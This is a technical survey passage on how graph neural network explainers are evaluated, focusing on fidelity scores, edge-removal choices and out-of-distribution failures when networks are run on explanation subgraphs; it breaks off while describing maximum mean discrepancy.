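# Plausibility and out-of-distribution robustness of explanations for graph neural networks

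## Graph neural networks, explanations and the data distribution

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input and computes its output by passing messages along the graph's edges. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao et al., 2022) lists finance, healthcare and social analysis among the uses of GNNs. A GNN makes a prediction by repeatedly applying many learned weights over a structure that differs from one input to the next, and nobody can tell the reason for the prediction by looking at the weights. Since 2019 researchers have therefore built explainers, methods that take a trained GNN and one of its predictions and identify the part of the input graph behind that prediction. To find or check that part, most of these methods alter the graph and run the network on what remains. The altered graph is often unlike any in the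 training data, so the network's output on it may be poor evidence about the original prediction.

### Message passing on a molecule

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Software usually stores it as an adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins node $i$ to node $j$ and 0 otherwise, and a feature matrix $X$, with one row of numbers per node. For example, nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms in which five carbons each carry a hydrogen atom and the sixth carries a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens). Its graph has 14 nodes, one per atom, and 14 edges, one per bond. Each node's features encode the type of atom.

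A GNN layer does three things, in the notation of Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. It computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes, aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, and updates the node's vector:

$$m_{ij}^{l}=\mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1},h_j^{l-1}),\qquad M_i^{l}=\mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l}: j\in N_i\}),\qquad h_i^{l}=\mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l},h_i^{l-1})$$

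Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $l$, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_i^{0}$ is its row of $X$. After one layer, the nitrogen's vector depends on the carbon and the two oxygens bonded to it. After two layers, it also depends on that carbon's neighbours in the ring, and after $k$ layers, on every atom within $k$ bonds.

The common architectures differ mainly in how they aggregate messages. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums them. A graph convolutional network (GCN) multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of edges plus one. A graph attention network (GAT) computes the multipliers with a softmax over the neighbours, so they sum to one. Deleting one bond in a GCN or a GAT therefore changes the weight of messages sent over other bonds.

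The step after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, such as predicting whether an account in a transaction network is fraudulent, a classifier predicts each node's label directly from that node's vector. In graph classification, such as predicting whether a molecule is mutagenic, the whole graph has one label. The network then needs a readout, a function that combines all node vectors into one graph vector, usually by sum, mean or maximum. A sum generally grows with the number of nodes. Taking the mean avoids this, but the result depends on the proportions of different nodes. For example, the nitro group supplies 3 of the 14 vectors in nitrobenzene, but 3 out of 3 if someone cuts it out and feeds it to the network alone.

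### What an explainer returns

Most explainers return an edge mask, which is a score for every edge. The user keeps the highest-scoring edges, which together with their endpoints form the explanation subgraph. Other explainers score nodes or features, or return a subgraph directly. The complement is what remains of the input graph after removing the explanation subgraph. If a network classifies nitrobenzene as a mutagen, a chemist might hope that the explanation is the nitro group, which has 3 atoms and 2 bonds. The complement then has 11 atoms and 11 bonds, and the bond that joined the two parts is in neither.

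The size of the explanation is mostly the user's choice. Ying and colleagues limited it to the size of the known answer on synthetic data and to 10 on real data. Explainers return explanations of different sizes by default, and *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, notes that no size is "good" in itself. Edge counts are also ambiguous, because software stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, which an explainer may score differently. The "top ten edges" can therefore represent between five and ten undirected edges.

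*Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as a compact subgraph that the network assigns to the same class as the whole graph. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a graph that is as close as possible to the input but that the network assigns to a different class. A class-level explanation, which the paper calls "model-level", is a pattern that is common to many graphs of one predicted class and that the network also assigns to that class when given the pattern alone. All three definitions depend on the network's output on a constructed graph, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs arises whichever algorithm is used.

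### How explainers find the subgraph

GNNExplainer was the first general method for the purpose, and later ones borrow its objective. It looks for the subgraph $G_S$, with features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S),\qquad |G_S|\le K_M$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $K_M$ is the size limit. The network's weights do not change during the search, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task reduces to finding a small subgraph on which the network's output is as certain as possible. Entropy is low whenever the network is confident of any class, so to explain a particular class $\hat y$, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the cross-entropy for that class.

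Trying every subgraph is out of the question. A graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ subsets of edges, which is 16,384 for nitrobenzene and over a billion for a molecule with 30 bonds. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a trainable number, squashes it to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid $\sigma$, and multiplies the adjacency matrix by the result:

$$\min_{M}\; -\log P\big(Y=\hat y \mid G=A\odot\sigma(M),\,X\big)+\text{penalties}$$

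The method starts from a random mask $M$, runs the network on the weighted graph, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent. It penalises the sum of the mask's entries to keep the explanation small, and the entropy of each entry to push the weights towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the low values. A similar mask can select node features. The step from subgraphs to a weighted graph relies on an inequality that holds only for convex functions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but defend the step by its results.

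During the search, the network therefore computes predictions for molecules whose bonds have weights such as 0.4. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) note that a mask value other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that the input did not contain, a risk they call "introduced evidence". A second weakness is that no term in the objective measures how likely the masked graph is under the training data. A bizarre graph therefore does as well as an ordinary one, provided the network assigns it to $\hat y$ with high probability.

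Other explainers differ in how far they move from the original input. Gradient methods compute how fast the class score changes as each edge or feature changes. The simplest need one backward pass on the unaltered graph, so they never run the network on a fragment. However, a gradient measures only local sensitivity and can be close to zero where the output has saturated. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the input, so it does run the network on partial graphs. Occlusion removes one node or edge at a time and records the change in the output.

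*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, a trained-mask method. It learns to produce masks by training a small network that takes the vectors of an edge's two endpoints and outputs the probability of keeping the edge. Training minimises much the same cross-entropy as GNNExplainer, but over many graphs at once, so PGExplainer can explain a new graph without new optimisation. Luo and colleagues found that it produced explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. SubgraphX, which also recurs in comparisons, searches over connected subgraphs by pruning nodes and scores each candidate by its average contribution to the prediction.

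In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) ran eight explainers on ten tasks and found that none was best on every task.

### The recurring datasets

A few datasets appear in nearly every study. Some come with a ground-truth motif, a small pattern known to determine the label.

- BA-2Motifs is a synthetic graph-classification dataset from Luo and colleagues, with 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes in the usual copy. Each graph is a random base graph with either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle attached, and the type of motif is the label. All node features equal 1, so only structure can carry information. A three-layer GIN with sum readout reaches 100% test accuracy in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026).
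- Tree-Cycles is a synthetic node-classification dataset from Ying and colleagues: a single graph of 871 nodes, made of a binary tree with 80 six-node cycles attached at random places. The label records whether a node belongs to a cycle.
- MUTAG and Mutagenicity both label molecules by whether they cause mutations in a *Salmonella* bacterium. The original MUTAG of 1991 has 188 nitro compounds of about 18 atoms each, according to *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025). Mutagenicity has 4,337 molecules of about 30 atoms, according to *MAGE* (2024). The papers on GNNExplainer and PGExplainer use the larger set but call it MUTAG, and some later studies use a version with 2,951 molecules under the same name. The usual ground truth is the groups NO₂ and NH₂ in mutagenic molecules; the non-mutagenic ones have none.
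- BBBP has 2,039 molecules of about 24 atoms, with labels for whether the compound crosses the blood–brain barrier. It has no ground-truth motif.
- MNIST superpixels turns images of handwritten digits into graphs. A node is a patch of similar pixels, with its position and brightness as features, and edges join nearby patches. The full version has 70,000 graphs of about 67 nodes; a smaller one keeps only the digits 0 and 1.

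The two motifs in BA-2Motifs are a house, which is a square with a triangular roof, and a five-node cycle. The cycle is the outline of the house, so deleting the one edge between roof and square turns the motif of one class into the motif of the other. This overlap matters for any test by deletion. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) built BA-HouseGrid, a dataset with house and grid motifs, because neither motif contains the other.

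### Two fidelity scores

For data without a known motif, the standard scores use the network itself as the judge. Let $f(G)_{y}$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $y$, its original prediction for $G$. Let $G^{m}$ be the explanation subgraph and $G^{1-m}$ the complement. Over $N$ graphs, Yuan and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

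Fid⁺ is the drop in predicted probability when the explanation is removed from the graph, and a high value suggests that the explanation was necessary for the prediction. Fid⁻ is the drop when only the explanation is kept, and a low value suggests that it was sufficient. Suppose the network gives nitrobenzene a 0.95 probability of being a mutagen, and the explanation is the nitro group. If the network gives the rest of the molecule 0.30 and the nitro group alone 0.90, then Fid⁺ is 0.65 and Fid⁻ is 0.05, both good scores. A variant counts changes in the predicted label instead of changes in probability.

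Both scores depend on the size of the explanation, since removing more of a graph tends to change the output more. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare explainers at equal sparsity, the fraction of the graph that the explanation leaves out. At a sparsity of 0.7 on BA-2Motifs they obtained these values, with a random choice as the baseline:

| Explainer | Fid⁺ (higher is better) | Fid⁻ (lower is better) |
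|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.497 | 0.534 |
| Grad-CAM (gradient-based) | 0.611 | 0.253 |
| PGExplainer | 0.113 | 0.023 |
| SubgraphX | 0.864 | 0.069 |

GNNExplainer is barely distinguishable from chance here. PGExplainer's result is stranger, because keeping only its selection preserves the prediction almost perfectly, yet removing that selection does far less damage than removing a random 30% of the graph. The random row is also hard to interpret. Removing that much at random usually breaks the motif, which is a good reason for the probability to fall. But it also produces a graph that the data-generating process would never produce, and Fid⁺ adds this unwanted effect to the effect of breaking the motif.

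Papers use the same names for different fidelity formulas, so comparing their scores requires checking the definitions. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) defines Fid⁺ on the explanation alone and Fid⁻ on the complement, the reverse of the survey's definitions. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) equates fidelity+ with sufficiency, while most others equate it with necessity. Amara and colleagues take absolute differences and use the true label instead of the predicted one. The sign of the difference can matter. SubgraphX has a Fid⁻ of −0.109 on one of the survey's text datasets because the network was on average more confident about the explanation than about the whole graph, which is a success under a signed score but an error under an absolute one.

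### Hard and soft removal

The formulas do not specify how to remove part of a graph. In hard removal, the evaluator deletes the unwanted edges and any nodes left without edges. In soft removal, the evaluator keeps every node and edge but gives the unwanted edges weight zero. For example, if the evaluator keeps only the nitro group of nitrobenzene, the network receives a graph of 3 atoms under hard removal. Under soft removal, the graph still has 14 atoms, 12 of its bonds have weight zero, and the readout still combines 14 vectors.

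Hard removal can split a graph into several disconnected pieces, and it usually makes the graph much smaller than the training graphs. Soft removal keeps the graph's size but may not remove much. Amara and colleagues explain that in the variant of GIN that accepts edge weights, the layer transforms the weight and adds it to the neighbour's vector, so an edge with weight zero still transmits that vector. They ranked explainers by fidelity under each kind of removal, and the top three differed between the two on five of six datasets.

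A third option is to keep the edges and set the features of the unwanted nodes to zero. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced SubgraphX, computes fidelity this way, on the grounds that deleting nodes changes the structure too much. This can also produce inputs unlike the training data. In BA-2Motifs, for example, every node has the feature 1, so a node with the feature 0 never occurs in training.

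In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (November 2026), Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni showed that even removing a single edge is ambiguous. An evaluator can delete the edge and let the network recompute everything that depends on it, or keep the edge and set its message to zero. For example, the nitrogen in nitrobenzene has three neighbours, one carbon and two oxygens. A layer that divides each message by the number of neighbours multiplies the carbon's message by 1/3. Deleting the two bonds to oxygen raises that multiplier to 1, whereas setting the two oxygen messages to zero leaves it at 1/3. Soft removal can have either effect, depending on whether the zero weight is applied before or after the layer computes its multipliers.

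For a GIN with sum aggregation, the two ways of removing edges are provably identical, and in Di Mauro and colleagues' experiments the GIN results agreed to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets. For GCNs and attention networks, the two can give different results. Di Mauro and colleagues built one edge ranking with each operation, then scored both rankings under each operation. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, the relative scores depended on which operation the evaluator used. A fidelity value for a GCN or an attention network therefore means little unless it is reported with the method used to remove the edges.

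### Three questions about one explanation

One can judge an explanation by whether the subgraph could have come from the data, whether it matches what experts or the dataset's designers consider the cause of the label, or whether it reflects what the network relies on. BA-2Motifs shows that these criteria can disagree. An explainer that returns exactly the five-node house matches the ground-truth motif, but the house alone has probability zero under the process that generated the data, because that process always attaches it to a base graph. The match also doesn't show that the network relies on the house. The house has six edges and the cycle has five, so with base graphs of equal size a network could separate the classes by counting edges, without detecting either shape. Yuan and colleagues accordingly call such motifs only "reasonable approximations" of the true explanation.

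Many papers, including Amara and colleagues in 2023 and Di Mauro and colleagues in 2026, use "plausibility" to mean agreement with human annotation. From here on, an explanation is plausible, or in-distribution, if it is likely under the distribution that produced the training graphs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not. Agreement with ground truth means that an explanation matches the known motif. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network relies on. Fidelity is a score that people use as evidence of faithfulness, but it can be misleading.

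Researchers disagree about whether to judge an explanation first by its fidelity to the network or by its agreement with human annotations. Nerini and colleagues argue that an explanation has to follow the network, which may have learned patterns other than the ones humans had in mind. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) relies mainly on human annotations where trustworthy ones exist, because a poor fidelity score may only show that the network generalises badly to altered graphs. Nerini and colleagues give the better account of what an explanation is for, but the 2026 paper identifies a real flaw in fidelity scores.

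An experiment by Amara and colleagues shows the fault. They used the ground-truth motifs as explanations and computed a faithfulness score from the network's output on each motif alone, where 1 is perfect. On four of the five datasets with known motifs, the score was only about 0.5. On BA-2Motifs, a random selection of edges scored higher than every explainer they compared. The score alone cannot show whether the networks had learned something other than the motifs, or had learned the motifs but failed to classify them once the rest of the graph was removed.

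## How graph neural networks fail on graphs unlike their training data

A network's test error is an average over graphs from the same source as its training graphs. If $P$ is the distribution behind both and $\ell$ is the loss on a graph $G$ with label $y$, the test set estimates

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(G,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(G),y)\big]$$

A graph with probability zero under $P$ contributes nothing to $R(f)$, whatever the network outputs for it. Two networks can therefore both have zero test error and disagree on every fragment an explainer cuts out. Networks with similar accuracy can also disagree on ordinary inputs. *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared training runs that used the same data and settings but different random initial weights. Up to a third of the wrongly classified nodes differed from one run to the next.

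### A house without its base graph

Cutting out a subgraph can change the prediction through the readout alone. For example, a graph like those in BA-2Motifs can have 25 nodes and 26 edges, made up of a 20-node tree with 19 edges, a 5-node house with 6 edges, and one edge joining them. Every node has the feature 1. In one round of sum aggregation, each node's new value is the sum of its neighbours' features, which equals its number of neighbours. A sum readout adds these values, counting every edge twice, and returns 2 × 26 = 52. A mean readout divides this by the number of nodes and returns 2.08.

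If an evaluator keeps only the house, the sum falls to 12, but the mean rises to 12/5 = 2.4. Soft removal keeps all 25 nodes, so the mean is 12/25 = 0.48. For comparison, the same tree with a five-node cycle in place of the house has 25 edges.

| Input | Sum readout | Mean readout |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph with house | 52 | 2.08 |
| Whole graph with cycle | 50 | 2.00 |
| House alone, hard removal | 12 | 2.40 |
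| House alone, soft removal | 12 | 0.48 |
| Tree alone, hard removal | 38 | 1.90 |

Suppose one network predicts "house" whenever the sum exceeds 51, and another whenever the mean exceeds 2.04. Both classify all whole graphs of this kind correctly by counting edges alone. Given only the house, the sum network predicts "cycle", as it does for every fragment of every graph in the dataset, because no fragment has more than 25 edges. For the house alone, the mean network predicts "house" under hard removal and "cycle" under soft removal. An evaluator testing whether the house is sufficient for the prediction would get results that depend on the readout and the type of removal, although the two networks make identical predictions on the whole dataset.

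*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) proved that such failures are possible for any task that a GNN can solve. The proof uses $d$-patterns, which describe what a $d$-layer network can compute about a node's surroundings. A node's 0-pattern is its feature. Its $d$-pattern consists of its $(d-1)$-pattern and a count of each $(d-1)$-pattern among its neighbours. If all nodes have the same feature, a node's 1-pattern amounts to its number of neighbours.

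A $d$-layer network gives the same output for any two nodes with the same $d$-pattern. Yehudai and colleagues showed that, with two more layers, a network can assign any value to each pattern in a finite set, independently of the others. Such a network can therefore output the right values on all patterns in the training distribution and arbitrary values on the rest. Suppose that every graph in a second distribution contains at least one pattern that never occurs in the training distribution. Then for any graph regression task that a depth-$d$ network can solve, some network of depth at most $d+3$ has zero error on the training distribution and an arbitrarily large error on every graph from the second.

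Yehudai and colleagues were interested in larger graphs, but the theorem doesn't require the unfamiliar graphs to be larger, so it also covers fragments. It assumes that node features come from a finite set and that edges have no features. It shows only that a bad network exists, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces one.

### What deleting an edge changes

Occlusion comes from image analysis, where blacking out a pixel leaves the image the same size and all other pixels in place. Deleting an edge from a sparse graph can change the graph far more. For example, deleting any edge from a tree splits it into two disconnected parts.

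*What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* (2023) measured how far the output vectors of ten untrained six-layer GINs moved when a node was deleted from one example graph. Deleting a node that left the graph connected moved the output by 0.0026 on average, whereas deleting one that split the graph moved it by 0.0162, about six times as much. The second deletion also reduced the number of six-step walks from a nearby node, along which messages travel, from 603 to 64. Because the networks were untrained, the difference comes from the architecture, and training could make it larger or smaller.

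Each additional layer of a graph neural network spreads the effect of a deleted edge one step further. In the house example, cutting the edge that joins the house to the tree changes the vector of the house node at that edge in the first layer, the vectors of its neighbours in the second, and those of the remaining house nodes, which are two steps away, in the third. One deletion outside the motif can therefore alter the vectors of all five motif nodes in a three-layer network.

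Deleting an edge and setting its message to zero can both push the network outside its training conditions. Di Mauro and colleagues note that zeroing the message can produce internal computations that never occurred in training.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* that deleting atoms or bonds from a molecule can break the valency rules, which fix how many bonds each kind of atom forms. Cutting the nitro group out of nitrobenzene, for instance, leaves a ring carbon with one bond too few. No stable molecule in a dataset has such a carbon, so the training data do not determine what a network outputs for the remaining fragment.

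### A clique detector and a house detector

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, gave an early example of an explanation that goes wrong in this way. They generated 2,000 graphs by attaching either cycles or cliques to random trees (in a clique, every pair of nodes shares an edge). A five-layer GCN learned to tell the two classes apart with 99% test accuracy. When they used occlusion to look for the edge that mattered most to the prediction "clique" on one graph, the result was an edge outside the clique. Deleting that edge split the graph in two, and the network had trained only on connected graphs. They concluded that the disconnection had probably caused the change in output, but did not test this inference by training a second network on disconnected graphs.

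They also measured the share of motif edges that each explainer ranked at the top, averaged over 1,600 graphs. Occlusion scored 0.86 on cliques, against 0.58 for random guessing, so the misleading case was not typical. On cycles it scored 0.39, slightly below random guessing (0.41). Unfamiliar inputs do not fully explain the poor result on cycles, because sensitivity analysis, which normally takes gradients on the unaltered graph, did no better (0.36). Perhaps the network detected cliques and predicted "cycle" whenever it found none, so that no cycle edge mattered much. CoGE, an explainer that Faber and colleagues built to compare only real graphs, scored 0.78 on cycles and 0.99 on cliques.

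Wu and colleagues found a clearer failure in a network that classified trees by whether a house, cycle or "crane" motif was attached. The network correctly labelled one whole graph "house". On the house motif alone, it gave "house" a probability of only 0.21, below the one-in-three chance of a correct guess. It gave 0.70 on another subgraph that contained less of the information that identifies a house. A removal test would therefore score the worse explanation higher.

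Across the dataset, the network's average probability for the right class was also much lower on the motifs alone (0.438) than on whole graphs (0.958). On MNIST superpixels, a different network's average fell from 0.982 to 0.408 when Wu and colleagues kept only the part that forms the digit. They also found that the motif network classified many different fragments as "cycle", just as the edge-counting network above would. Part of the drop on motifs could still be due to removing cues in the base graph that the network relied on.

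Amara and colleagues took a GIN trained on MUTAG and projected its graph vectors after the readout onto two dimensions. The explanation subgraphs of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones, and the network classified these subgraphs as non-toxic although they were valid toxic fragments. Two-dimensional projections can distort distances, but two projection methods showed the same pattern.

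### Graph size and extrapolation

An explanation subgraph is nearly always smaller than the graph it came from, so research on how networks handle graphs of different sizes is relevant. *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes size generalization, which usually means learning on small graphs and predicting on larger ones, from size transferability, which compares the outputs of one fixed network on graphs of different sizes. Testing an explanation is closer to measuring size transferability.

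Yehudai and colleagues tested whether ordinary training leads to the bad solutions that their theorem allows. They labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed "teacher" network and trained a "student" network to reproduce it, so a perfect solution existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes shared an edge with probability 0.3. The student's error was practically zero on new graphs of this kind but rose as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. When the researchers lowered the edge probability to keep the average number of neighbours constant, the student did much better on large graphs. The main problem was thus the change in local structure, not the number of nodes. Deeper networks did worse, as one would expect if they respond to more detailed patterns. Results from training on large graphs and testing on small ones were consistent with this explanation.

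They also trained networks on the smallest half of the graphs in seven real datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 percentage points on five datasets and rose on the other two. How much local patterns differed between small and large graphs did not reliably predict the change in accuracy. The difference was about the same in NCI1 and D&D, two biological datasets, yet accuracy fell by almost 10 points on NCI1 and rose by 5 on D&D.

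In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the small fully connected networks that GNNs use to compute messages and updates. With the common ReLU activation, the output of such a network soon becomes almost linear along any straight line from the origin once the line leaves the training range. They proved this for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, and in their experiments straight lines fitted the outputs with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The network therefore fails to follow most curved functions beyond its training data. It can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only if the training data cover all directions.

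That condition fails when an input is constant, as the node features are in BA-2Motifs. The training data then contain no information about how a network should respond when an evaluator sets a feature to zero.

GNNs can extrapolate when their architecture suits the task. Xu and colleagues proved that a network with sum aggregation and sum readout extrapolates poorly when it has to find the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. A one-layer network with a maximum readout extrapolates well if the training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest numbers of neighbours. Training only on cycles or ladders does not meet this condition. Taking minima in the aggregation and readout helps with shortest paths, because the standard algorithm takes a minimum at each step. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) continues this line of work with specially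 constructed training graphs and tests on graphs of 64 and 1,024 nodes. However, nobody knows the right algorithm for a property such as mutagenicity, so the architecture cannot be chosen to match it.

Most experiments train GNNs on small graphs and test them on large ones, but two recent studies cover the opposite direction, which is the one that matters for explanations. *Going with the Flow* (2025) trained GNNs to estimate Banzhaf values, which measure each player's influence in a cooperative game. The networks did worse when going from large graphs to small ones than from small to large. *CTS-Bench* (2026) tested predictions about the layout of computer chips. The networks reached an $R^2$ of about 0.90 on designs of the types used in training, but between 0.0 and 0.2 on a much smaller design of a new type. That design also differed in structure, so the result does not isolate the effect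 of size.

Theoretical guarantees depend on how similar the graphs are. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) defines a distance between graphs of any size, sparse or dense, and shows that message-passing networks give similar outputs for two graphs that are close enough. This is a strong result for small edits, but an explanation that keeps 6 of 26 edges is unlikely to be a small edit.

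### Accuracy on shifted test graphs

Whole test graphs from a different distribution provide clearer evidence than fragments, because each whole graph has a true label. The correct output for a fragment is often unclear. For example, nobody has measured whether a ring with a missing bond causes mutations.

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the standard benchmark and covers two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while the relation between input and label, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. In a concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, for instance because a colour that accompanied one digit in training no longer does. The table shows results for ordinary training, as ROC-AUC × 100 for HIV and percentage accuracy for the other datasets. HIV is a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit the virus, and a scaffold is a molecule's core structure.

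| What changes at test time | Dataset | Inside the distribution | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger base graphs | Motif | 92.3 | 51.7 |
| New type of base graph | Motif | 92.6 | 68.7 |
| Molecule size | HIV | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| Molecular scaffold | HIV | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| Number of citation links | Cora | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Publication year | Arxiv | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| New colours | Coloured MNIST | 78.0 | 28.6 |
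| Correlation of colour and digit | Coloured MNIST | 90.0 | 42.9 |

The Motif rows bear most directly on explanations. The motif alone determines the label, and it appears intact in the test graphs. Yet when Gui and colleagues trained on motifs attached to wheels, trees and ladders, then tested on the same motifs attached to paths, accuracy fell by 24 points. The network's response to a motif depended on the graph around it, and an explanation subgraph often has nothing around it. The loss varies widely, however, and the change of publication year lowered accuracy by less than two points.

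Gui and colleagues also tried nine training methods designed to handle shifts, and most did about as well as ordinary training. On Motif with larger base graphs, the best of them reached 52.7%. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that covariate and concept shifts can be properly separated only in synthetic data or by adding artificial features. Gui and colleagues also note that changing the correlations changes the inputs. The objection is about what causes performance to drop, and it doesn't dispute that performance drops.

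GOOD is still in use. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) uses it to test networks built to find stable subgraphs, and *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) applies its protocol to twelve methods. The losses have not gone away either:

- *GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark with shifts in time and problem size, lists generalization outside the training distribution among the key challenges for current methods.
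- *SCL-GNN* (2026) tested several methods on a citation network, and all of them lost accuracy as the gap in time between training and test papers grew.
- *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) compared a test set of new scaffolds with a random one of the same size. A GCN's ROC-AUC was lower on the new scaffolds in five of six molecular datasets, and on BBBP the difference was 0.28. These figures come from a single untuned run for each split.

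### Networks that tolerate missing edges

Some networks perform almost as well on graphs unlike their training data. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), networks learned to assign nodes to communities on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, and their performance fell by only about 2% on graphs of up to 700 nodes. A node's label in this task depends mostly on its neighbourhood, which changes little as the graph grows. When the task was to count the triangles in the whole graph, a GIN succeeded at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs, while GPS and NSD, two architectures with more global components, kept their performance.

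*Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) deleted random edges from a clustered graph. The accuracy of a GCN and of GATv2, an attention network, remained stable with up to 30% of edges removed. The paper suggests that nodes in the same cluster stay only a few steps apart even after many deletions. If so, the robustness comes from the density of the clusters and probably would not extend to trees or molecules.

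Accuracy also depends on which edges change. *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) altered up to 12% of the edges in graphs whose label depended on the number of edges between clusters. Changes within clusters hardly affected accuracy, while changes between clusters reduced it quickly. But changing edges between clusters can also change the correct label, so the drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean the network failed.

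These results are good reasons not to assume that every altered graph produces a meaningless output. They do not make the usual tests reliable, because an explainer chooses edges for their effect rather than at random, and the tests often remove far more than 30% of the edges. For example, keeping only the house in the 26-edge graph removes 77% of them. Robustness also has to hold for the particular network and graphs under study, and average accuracy after random deletions is weak evidence of how a network handles one chosen fragment.

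### Explanations and adversarial changes

An adversarial attack on a GNN searches for a small change to a graph, such as a few added or deleted edges, that makes the network's prediction wrong. Such changes affect the network more than random changes of the same size. In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), edge changes chosen by an optimization method moved a GCN's internal vectors on MUTAG further than changes chosen by any other method tested, at every level of change.

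Many explainers run a similar search for a different purpose. With an objective like GNNExplainer's, which does not penalise unlikely graphs, the search can end at an input where the network's output is high or low by accident. Faber and colleagues warned in 2020 that explanations can blend with adversarial attacks for this reason. A graph with 26 edges has about 67 million edge subsets, nearly all of them unlike any training graph, so a thorough search has many chances to find such an input. A good fidelity score is therefore weaker evidence when the explainer found the subgraph by optimising that score.

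## Measuring whether an explanation could have come from the data

Bechtoldt and Bender (2025), in *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation*, report that their method reliably generates in-distribution counterfactuals. How convincing such a claim is depends on how it was checked. Nobody knows the true distribution behind a real dataset, so every check uses a stand-in. There are four main kinds.

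| Check | What it compares | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph statistics | Node degrees, triangles and eigenvalues in two sets of graphs | A set of explanations with unusual structure | One bad explanation in a large set; wrong atom types |
| Network embeddings | Vectors that the GNN computes for two graphs | Changes that affect the network | Whether the change is larger than normal variation |
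| Density model | One graph with a generator fitted to the training graphs | A single improbable graph | Whatever the generator failed to learn |
| Domain rules | One graph with fixed rules, such as chemical valency | Impossible graphs | Possible graphs that are unlike the data |

### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Beyond MMD* (2025) describes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples, as the most common measure for judging generated graphs. The version that explanation papers use goes back to *GraphRNN* (2018), a paper on a network that generates graphs. It first reduces each graph to a histogram. Three histograms are usual, and recent work such as *Generator-based Graph Generation via Heat Diffusion* (2026) still uses them:

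- The degree histogram gives the share of nodes with each number of edges.
- The clustering histogram collects one coefficient per node, $c_i = 2T_i/\big(d_i(d_i-1)\big)$, where $d_i$ is the node's degree and $T_i$ the number of triangles it belongs to. The coefficient is 1 if all the node's neighbours are joined to each other and 0 if none are.
- The spectrum histogram collects the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian $I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. They lie between 0 and 2 and depend on the structure of the whole graph. For example, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces.

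The earth mover's distance $W(x,y)$ between two histograms is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of nodes moved times the distance moved. A kernel turns this distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, with a parameter $\sigma$ that sets how quickly similarity falls:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{W(x,y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

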